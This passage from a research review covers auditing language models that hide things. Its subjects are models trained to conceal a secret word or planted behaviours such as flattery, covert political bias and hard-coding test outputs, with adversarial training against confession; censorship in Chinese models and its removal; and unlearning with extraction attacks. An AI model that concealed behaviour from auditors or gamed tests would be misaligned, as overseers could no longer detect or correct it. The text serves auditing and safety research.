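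Reading activations failed for a different reason. The model must use the hidden word internally to give a useful hint, but it can refuse a direct question with the same reply whatever the word is, so it may never activate the secret. This would explain why the logit lens had 84.0% success on hints and only 4.1% on direct questions. An auditor who examined only refusals could easily conclude that the model had no secret.

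In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained one set of models to give hints about a hidden word and another to refuse requests for it. They used a version of the logit lens to compare each model's activations with those of the original. The word stood out when a model gave hints, but in some refusals, especially by the models trained to refuse, it was hardly more prominent than chance.

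A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the activations almost perfectly, even on unrelated questions. The training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the classifier may have learned to recognise each model from other traces of its fine-tuning, and the secret may not have been active on every question.

### The effect of unrelated chat

In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the hidden-word and gender models without unrelated chat data. They later reported that this had made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective on the hidden-word model. If every training example concerns one word, the model can shift its activations towards that word on all text, because training doesn't penalize the shift. The logit lens then detects a side effect of narrow training that a commercial model trained on many kinds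 of data might not have.

They added the unrelated chat to prevent this, and the scores above come from the corrected models. The correction matters for other studies too, since researchers often plant secrets with small, specialised datasets. A method that works on a model trained this way also needs to be tested on one with more varied training.

### Training another model to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, improved the reading of activations by fine-tuning a language model to answer plain-English questions about them. The oracle's question contains placeholder tokens, where the researchers insert the activations of the model under investigation:

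h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

In this formula, h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the activation from the other model, and the double bars mean a vector's length. Rescaling v to the length of h keeps the inserted information at a consistent strength. The oracle learned from about a million examples, none from a model with a planted secret.

On the direct questions, the oracle identified the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle tends to answer even when it has little evidence, so an auditor cannot easily tell which answers to trust.

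Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the secret-keeping model's activations could make it worse at naming the hidden word. For one group of hint-giving models, an oracle trained only on the original chat model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same word. The word was still detectable in the last oracle's own activations, so the information had reached that oracle but did not appear in its answer. A failed reading can therefore come from a fault in the tool, even when the secret is present.

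*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona to the model, trained to report honestly on the first. Anthropic's original auditing game used a model that exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. The persona detected this behaviour with 96% accuracy, compared with a reported baseline close to zero.

### Stronger training against confession

The secret-keeping models above received fairly light adversarial training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared two strengths of training on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. These models conceal their own behaviour, so they can reveal it by exhibiting it as well as by confessing to it.

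The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on conversations that demonstrated it, and the other on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model that behaved that way. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, especially those trained on documents.

To stop this, the researchers instructed a version of Anthropic's Claude to play the fictional model with the hidden behaviour, and had another language model try to get it to confess. An automated editor removed the confessions from its replies, and the edited conversations became training data for the Llama models. The lighter training was supervised fine-tuning on the edited replies. The stronger training used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. The edited replies were good examples and the original confessions were bad ones.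 In simplified form, the loss for one answer is

Good example: 1 − σ( β(r − z) )

Bad example: 1 − σ( β(z − r) )

where r is log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, and z is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. The loss for a confession falls as the confession becomes less probable. Supervised fine-tuning has no such term. Models trained with KTO confessed less often.

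Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective in Anthropic's original game, but people can't play again once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The investigator questions a model over many turns with one additional tool, then makes ten predictions, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

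Stronger training against confession generally made the behaviours harder to find, but how much harder depended on how the researchers had planted them. The average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received the lighter training, and 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. These groups differ in both planting method and training strength, so the training against confession can't account for the whole gap.

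The effect was much smaller among the document-trained models. The best tool, which had the models continue plain text without chat formatting, succeeded 86.6% of the time after the lighter training and 82.6% after the stronger training. The training had taught the models not to confess in conversation, but they had learned about the behaviour from ordinary documents, and continuing a document still revealed much of it. After the stronger training, no tool helped much with the models that had learned from demonstrations. The best one improved on ordinary questioning by only 2.1 percentage points.

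Stronger training also made reading or altering activations less useful. On document-trained models with lighter training, five such tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its solutions. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have learned more from the same information.

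In Sheshadri and colleagues' original KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the pairs contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so some models learned to write the user's next message. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so this error does not explain the final results.

### Concealment or lost self-knowledge

A model that rarely confesses may be concealing its behaviour well, or it may have become worse at describing it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) investigated this by having the document-trained AuditBench models answer ordinary chat questions, then training the original Llama chat model to match their output probabilities on those answers. The paper calls the trained copy a student.

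After the lighter training, the AuditBench models confessed 22% of the time on average when asked directly, while their students averaged 65%, counting each student's highest rate during training. The researchers found that the result did not depend on using the highest rate. The students had apparently picked up knowledge of the behaviour more readily than the tendency to hide it. In a separate test, removing every example that openly showed the behaviour made no significant difference. Students of a model with no planted behaviour almost never "confessed" to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so most of the confessions were not artefacts of the copying process.

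For the KTO models, the confession rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. KTO may have taught a stronger tendency to conceal, which passed to the students along with the behaviour, but Prasanna and colleagues think it more likely that KTO damaged the models' ability to recognise and describe what they did. When they used a tool that translates activations into English, its output included the behaviour in 32–41% of cases for the models with lighter training and 5–6% for the KTO models.

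The KTO models also displayed their behaviours in response to unrelated requests. When asked to edit a sentence about restaurant prices, one model that was supposed to care about animal welfare also recommended looking into where the restaurant got its ingredients. This looks more like the output of a disrupted model than careful concealment.

The evidence does not rule out stronger concealment. Some students of the KTO models confessed more often early in training and less often later, as they would if they had first learned the behaviour and then learned to hide it. If the damage explanation is mostly right, though, some of the models may have had less to confess, and AuditBench's lower success rates overstate how well KTO hides information that a model can still describe.

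## Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies, including Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek and MiniMax, have released open-weight chat models that suppress political information for ordinary users. Some of the researchers who studied planted secrets have since used these models to test whether their methods work on real products.

The models often answer falsely instead of refusing. Unlike a refusal, a fluent false answer gives the user no sign that something is missing. When researchers asked Qwen3-32B how government policies had affected Uyghur traditions in Xinjiang, it replied that the government had always protected them. The same model occasionally answered questions about the Uyghurs truthfully.

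### What the Chinese standards require

China has published official tests of what a chat model must and must not refuse. The first set appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told companies to correct unsafe output through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the successor standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect in November 2025, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

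The 2025 standard lists 31 risks. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism and pornography. To reduce these risks, the standard suggests suppression training with adversarial prompts, in which developers keep a bank of questions that provoke risky output and use it to optimise the model. It also suggests fine-tuning on safety examples that a human reviewer has approved.

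For the refusal tests, a company needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. In a separate test, at least 90% of its output must be free of all 31 risks.

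These limits may help explain the false answers. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail, and so would one that often harmed the national image, but a model that answered in the government's terms could pass. The standard calls for accuracy and does not instruct developers to make models lie, but it defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception". It does not include the test questions, so outsiders can't check how political they are.

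In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, and the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the difference.

### Evidence about the training

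The developers have not published their censorship data, so researchers have to infer the training from its effects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The activations then also matched on other prompts, but not on political subjects sensitive in China. The same procedure on Llama 2 found no such gap. Alibaba's training after the base model therefore seems to have treated these subjects differently, although the result doesn't show what the training examples contained.

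DeepSeek's R1 is a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own training. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because any other model would probably look less censored on prompts chosen because R1 censors them.

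*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that R1's official app also has filters that can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Studies of the downloaded model measure only the censorship that comes from training.

Some of the withheld material appears in R1's written reasoning. For 99 heavily censored topics, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted words related to the prompt and nearly always found more in the reasoning than in the final answer. The count is a rough measure, because reasoning can repeat words from the question without containing facts the answer omits.

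### From refusals to official answers

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) gave several generations of Qwen the same 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
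| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would rate the newest model as the least censored. But refusals rose before they fell, and 16 prompts are too few to establish a trend. The judge is another limitation, since AI judges agreed with a human only a little more than half the time on a related task with eight categories.

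A much larger study of models that accept images supports the same conclusion. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 responses from nine models. Across four generations of Qwen, the models refused less often and advanced the government's account more often. For example, a model might describe the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks as a military parade.

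Yang and colleagues also found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, even in the two models from outside China. Chinese companies didn't train those two to censor, so the effect may come from the Chinese text in their pretraining data, much of which was presumably written under censorship.

Changing the language of a question can also reveal what information a model contains. Frank found that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English with accurate detail, including questions about Tiananmen Square, but refused questions about the same subject in Chinese.

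Not every Chinese model behaves like this. Frank also tested a larger group of models on 32 prompts about China and matching prompts about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE censored the prompts about China more often, by 74 percentage points. One version of DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no difference, although its gap was 75 points in an earlier test with only eight prompts.

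### Ninety questions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to recover censored facts. Its experiments mainly used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

A language model wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. Another model scored each answer 0 if it was false, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was accurate. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, subject to a limit on how many could come from one subject, and set ten aside for tuning their methods.

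This scoring favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses. A question it refuses all five times averages 50, while one it answers falsely four times and accurately once averages 20, so the second is more likely to enter the test even though the model sometimes answers it correctly. Such questions suit the study because an occasional correct answer is evidence that the model knows the facts. But the test uses only the worst-scoring tenth of the original set, so the results don't show how often Qwen3 misleads people in general.

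The researchers then compiled a list of facts that a good answer would contain. They had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times. They then split its answers into single claims, merged the duplicates, and kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts for the 90 remaining questions. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, one fact was that he had helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

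Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. Gemini checked whether each answer stated, contradicted or omitted each reference fact. The researchers reported the average for a single answer and a pooled result for all ten. In the pooled result, a fact counts as recovered if more answers state it than contradict it. For example, a fact counts if two answers state it, one contradicts it and seven omit it. Like the coverage scores for books, the pooled result shows more than a single user would see.

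The reference list is limited because two American models determined its contents and someone could guess a few of the facts from the question. Others are much harder to guess, such as the year the founder of Falun Gong left China.

### Fine-tuning on honesty

For honesty fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues adapted data from *Split Personality Training*. In each example, the assistant answers a question under hidden instructions to behave either normally or deceptively. The user then asks whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased. The model trains only on the final reply, which truthfully assesses the earlier one. Qwen3-32B wrote these replies. None of the data concerned the censored subjects.

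The table compares this training with other methods. Results are pooled and given in per cent. "Contradicted" means the model contradicted the fact more often than it stated it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
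| Opening words of the reply supplied | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Plain text without chat formatting | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

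Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered from the smaller model from 26.5% to 73.2%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have already learned nearly all of them. After fine-tuning, the two models produced similar shares of the facts, so most of the original gap came from the smaller model withholding more facts rather than having learned fewer.

The facts that stayed hidden are harder to interpret, because the models may never have learned some of them. The 2025 standard also calls for developers to filter prohibited material out of pretraining data. If the companies did filter their data, they evidently left a lot in.

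Removing the refusal direction, the activation pattern that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusals, cut the smaller model's refusals from 17.6% of its answers to 0.6%, but raised the share of answers containing at least one falsehood from about 45% to 58%. The false answers evidently don't depend on the same internal signal as refusals, and a model that almost never refuses has more opportunities to give them.

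Having the model write the user's next message worked best on the planted secrets but worst here. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored.

No method eliminated the falsehoods. After honesty fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's answers still contradicted at least one reference fact, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The lowest rate for Qwen3-32B was 16.9%, with plain text.

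Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models, but only with the two prompting methods that had worked best, because fine-tuning models that large would have been too demanding.

| Facts recovered (%) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26.1 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 92.0 | 87.4 | 67.2 |
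| Plain text without chat formatting | 86.7 | 91.7 | 80.5 |

These models had clearly learned most of the information they withheld. It is unknown whether honesty fine-tuning would work as well on them as it did on the smallest Qwen model.

### Why ordinary chat data helped

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers unrelated to honesty, also made the Qwen models more truthful about censored subjects. The improvement disappeared when the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2. Honesty was then lower than before training according to the study's main text, but close to the original level according to its appendix.

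One explanation is that almost any further training disturbs the censorship, much as harmless data weakened Llama 2's refusals. But if this were the whole explanation, training on DeepSeek's answers should have helped too. The researchers also suggest that ordinary instruction data may encourage honesty in general, but both versions contained ordinary instructions, so this alone wouldn't explain the difference either.

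Another possibility is that the model picks up the outlook of whoever wrote the answers. The original Alpaca answers came from a Western model, and the researchers suggest that these answers may lead Qwen to adopt "non-Chinese values". This explanation fits the Alpaca results best, but it can't explain the honesty data, where replies written by Qwen generally worked better than replies written by Anthropic's Claude.

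The style of the answers could also matter. If DeepSeek's answers resembled what Qwen would have written, training on them would have changed the weights less. Nobody has tested this. Training on answers to the same questions from several Chinese and Western models, matched for length and style, would help separate the explanations. The existing comparisons between datasets used only the ten questions set aside for tuning, so chance may account for some of the differences.

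The prompting results give some support to the idea of disruption. Filling the prompt with truthful answers to other questions helped a great deal, but random chat also helped noticeably. Censorship training may have focused on the first question in a conversation and may be less effective later. Honesty still seems to contribute something, because the honesty data worked better than Alpaca.

### Models judging their own answers

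Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their false answers. They counted an answer as truthful if its overall accuracy score was above 50 out of 100, it mentioned more than half of the reference facts and it contradicted none. They counted an answer as untruthful if it scored 50 or lower and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They left out mixed cases, which makes the task easier than judging every answer.

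They measured success by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers not flagged)

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore (80.9 + 91.7)/2 = 86.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
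| The model judges its answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The smaller model could judge its answers well when they were presented as another model's. When prompted to admit its own errors, it did worse than guessing, flagging more truthful answers than untruthful ones. The information it needed was available in one role but not the other, as it would be in a suppressed model.

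A model could recognise a false answer without knowing the true one, simply by learning what propaganda sounds like. Self-classification is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the recovered facts, though it could help an auditor who has no list of correct answers.

The linear probes were trained on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the assistant made the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The probes used the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. They also worked on answers about Chinese politics, which the training data did not cover.

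This transfer makes the result more convincing than high accuracy on familiar examples would. Frank's probes, trained on 48 prompts, separated political questions from others perfectly, but they also perfectly separated prompts that had been labelled at random. With thousands of activation values and so few examples, some combination of values will fit almost any labels.

Even so, Casademunt and colleagues' probes may not detect truth. On TruthfulQA, they were only slightly better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones. They also wrongly flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers. They may respond partly to an evasive or official tone.

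### Censorship that returns

Frank tried to remove the censorship by editing activations. The method finds a direction v, of length 1, that separates politically sensitive prompts from comparable ones, then changes the activations h to

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h · v measures how strongly the direction is present. Setting α to 1 removes it, and a larger α pushes the activations the opposite way. In a combined test of three models, two Chinese and one from Microsoft, this method produced few major errors. But accurate answers rose only from 15 of 32 to 17, and evasive ones fell only from six to four.

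After the edit, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen Square, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. The edit's strength, α, ranged from 2 to 20 and may also have contributed to the errors. But removing a safety direction at similar strengths caused no wrong events, so strength alone probably doesn't explain them.

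Perplexity, an American search company, used fine-tuning to produce a version of R1 without the censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered questions and factual answers about them. Unlike honesty fine-tuning, training on these answers could add facts that R1 lacked, so its success is little evidence of what R1 already contained. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes tests on more than 1,000 examples, intended to ensure that the model remained fully "uncensored".

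In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the censorship could return after quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Their method gives a model the start of a list of forbidden subjects, lets it continue the list, and then checks separately whether it refuses requests about each subject. When they tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model, it refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive subjects at full precision and all ten after quantisation.

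The rounded model had received no further training to censor. A plausible explanation is that Perplexity's fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled enough of the change to restore the old behaviour. If so, the fine-tuning had suppressed the censorship without removing it, much as the censorship training had left the facts in the model.

The difference affected Perplexity's customers. A company engineer confirmed that Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was serving the rounded one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

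## Private facts and fictitious authors

Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have companies delete their personal data. If a chat model has learned someone's birthplace or medical history from a web page, its developer might train it to withhold those facts. To check the result properly, the developer would need a second model that had never seen the page, and pretraining one would cost far too much. TOFU, the benchmark used in several of the tests described earlier, avoids this expense because the authors in it are invented.

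### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors for their benchmark, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), and write twenty questions and answers about each. They wanted to imitate the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They considered famous people a poor test because so many documents mention them that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean.

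In a trial batch of 50, the fictitious authors were too alike. Most were born in the 1970s, many of them in 1975, and their book titles often contained "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

Pretraining data doesn't mention these people, so a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on all 200 authors and chose 2, 10 or 20 of them as the forget set. They fine-tuned another copy on only the remaining authors. This second copy is the retrained model that the definition of removal requires, and making it takes only a short fine-tuning run.

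They compare the two models using a truth ratio for each question:

R = [average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

The length is the number of tokens in the answer, and the power keeps long answers from scoring low just for their length. The average covers five wrong answers. One question asks what Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer might be romance. In a hypothetical case, a model that gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.3 has a ratio of 0.5. A model that was never trained on text about her might give the right and wrong answers about the same probability, for a ratio near 1. The right answer is a paraphrase of the training text because training inflates the probability of the exact wording.

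Forget quality compares the two models' ratios over all the questions about forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but it shows only that the test did not detect a difference between the models on this one measure of their output.

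The benchmark's other main score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. A single bad result lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and researchers were still using it in 2026. TOFU's main weakness is that models learn about its fictitious authors in a brief final round of training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to suppress than facts from pretraining.

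### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The most obvious method replaces the true answers in the forget set with phrases such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on them:

L_IDK(θ) = −E_F[ log π_θ(y_idk | x) ]

Here E_F averages over the forget set, x is a question, and y_idk is the new answer. Another version uses the DPO loss from Llama 3's training, with "I don't know" as the chosen answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable, so they used the simpler loss and added ordinary training on the retain set.

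The target answer is the same no matter who the question is about, so a model can reduce this loss by answering every question with a claim of ignorance. In training, only examples from the retain set discourage this.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, supplies no replacement answer. Its loss depends only on the true answer y:

L_GA(θ) = E_F[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

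This loss has no minimum. The logarithm is about −6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and −13.8 for one in a million, so the model can always lower the loss further by making an already negligible answer even less likely.

The updates also get larger as the model forgets. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple classifier, in which the push against the true answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. The push is 99 times as strong when p has fallen to 0.01 as when the model has memorised the answer and p is 0.99. The largest updates therefore come when there is almost nothing left to forget, and they also damage the model's grammar and its knowledge of unrelated facts, which depend on the same weights.

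When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget two TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply, a result they call catastrophic collapse. Adding the ordinary loss on the retain set, a method called gradient difference, helps but does not reliably prevent this. Maini and colleagues instead tried to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. After two passes through the forget set, its answer to a question about an author's plans ended in "running running running".

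### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a rescaled DPO loss with the chosen answer left out. Only the answer to be suppressed remains:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_F[ log(1 + r^β) ], where r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

π_ref is the model before this training, so r starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one can't go below zero. For each example, its update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by

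W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β set to 0.1, the multiplier changes as follows:

| How much less likely the answer has become | W |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| 100 times | 0.77 |
| 10 billion times | 0.18 |
| 10²⁰ times | 0.02 |

Because r covers the whole answer, a 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when each token becomes only about three times less likely. NPO thus begins exactly like gradient ascent, then makes smaller updates on the examples the model has stopped reproducing. With a very small β, it behaves like gradient ascent throughout.

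Zhang, Lin and colleagues also proved that NPO moves the weights away from their starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The distance grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 1,000 updates to 2,000 doubles the distance under gradient ascent and adds a small, roughly fixed amount under NPO.

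On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, only NPO combined with the retain loss achieved meaningful forget quality while keeping most of the model's usefulness. When the researchers gave the retain loss more weight, the method passed the test even with 180 of the 200 authors to forget.

A logarithm still grows without limit, and Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *UNDIAL* that NPO also collapses if training goes on long enough. On a different benchmark, their NPO models hardly changed at first, forgot for a short time and then collapsed, so a developer would have had to stop training at just the right moment. UNDIAL instead trains the model to match a fixed target, which is the original model's predictions with the score of each memorised token lowered by a set amount.

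*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses a loss that drops to zero once the model's next-token predictions for the forgotten text are uncertain enough. On TOFU, the method scored at least 0.800 on a combined measure of usefulness and forgetting, ahead of every competitor on the smaller of two models. But a model retrained without the forgotten text scored 0.655 in the version with two authors to forget. A model scores higher on this measure if it gives the true answers even less probability than the retrained model does. Such low probabilities may be what a developer wants from suppression, but they make the edited model easier to tell from a retrained one.

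### A test on real people

Results on invented authors may not carry over to real people. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write twenty questions about each. They kept the 466 people about whom Llama 3 8B answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. They put a tenth of these people in the forget set and trained on half of each person's questions, then used the other half to test whether the suppression covered facts that the training had not mentioned.

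No retrained model exists for real people, so the scores compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The forget score is the percentage fall in accuracy on the forget set, and the retain score is the percentage of accuracy retained on everyone else. Training included an ordinary loss on the retain set in every row except the first.

| Training | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", without retain examples | 96.5 | 3.2 |
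| "I don't know" | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| DPO with "I don't know" preferred | 32.1 | 81.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Nonsense | 70.8 |
| NPO | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Refusal that names the person | 81.1 | 76.3 |

In the first row, the model claimed ignorance of almost everyone. Training on retain examples reduced this problem, but the model still lost about two-fifths of its accuracy on people it was supposed to discuss normally.

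NPO looks much weaker here than on TOFU. These facts came from pretraining, and many probably appear in a large number of documents. The scoring may also contribute. The automated judge counted an answer as correct unless it contradicted the reference, so a vague reply could pass as knowledge.

The last row is Liu, Zhu and colleagues' own method, which uses refusals such as "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond". They also created extra questions by swapping names. A question about Robert Burns's nationality became one about Hammond, with a refusal as the answer. Swapped questions about people in the retain set were paired with the original model's answers. The method had the best balance of forgetting and retention in the table. Naming the person in the refusal was not enough by itself, since the same method scored 100 for forgetting and 0.06 for retention without any retain examples.

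### Neighbouring facts and invented answers

Unlearning tends to do the most damage to knowledge similar to what the model is meant to forget. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama 2 forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got worse almost as soon as its answers about those ten did. Answers about real authors held up better, and answers about general facts hardly changed. A benchmark that tested only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

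The methods also differ in what the model produces instead of the missing answer. Gradient ascent tends to produce repeated words or gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models trained to reply "I don't know" sometimes gave that reply to common-sense questions. NPO with a retain loss produced fluent sentences of the right form but with the wrong details. On TOFU this counts as success, because a model that had never read about an author would also guess. For a real person, it means a model that used to state their birthplace correctly now states a false one with equal confidence.

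### Refusals that reveal the secret

A refusal avoids false statements but can itself reveal information. If a model answers questions about thousands of people but declines to discuss one, it draws attention to that person. The model must also recognise the name to refuse, so the training still teaches it the name.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested how much an outsider could learn about what a model had been trained to forget, using only the model's written replies and examples of questions it still answered. In tests on three language models, three benchmarks and three suppression methods, including DPO and NPO, the outsider could identify the forgotten person or organisation with 100% accuracy and reconstruct up to 95% of the questions the model had been trained not to answer.

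A question can be as sensitive as its answer. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant trained not to link a certain patient with HIV treatment. If it refuses only when a question mentions both, the refusal confirms the link. A legal assistant could reveal a planned company acquisition in the same way.

The 95% is a best case, and the benchmarks are small and regular compared with what users might ask a commercial model. The attack also depends on the hidden person appearing in material the model still discusses. That is realistic for anyone with both public and private facts on record, but not for somebody the outsider had no reason to think of. Au and colleagues found that the usual forgetting scores did not predict which models would leak this way, so a developer who relied on them would get no warning.

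### A planted sentence that came back

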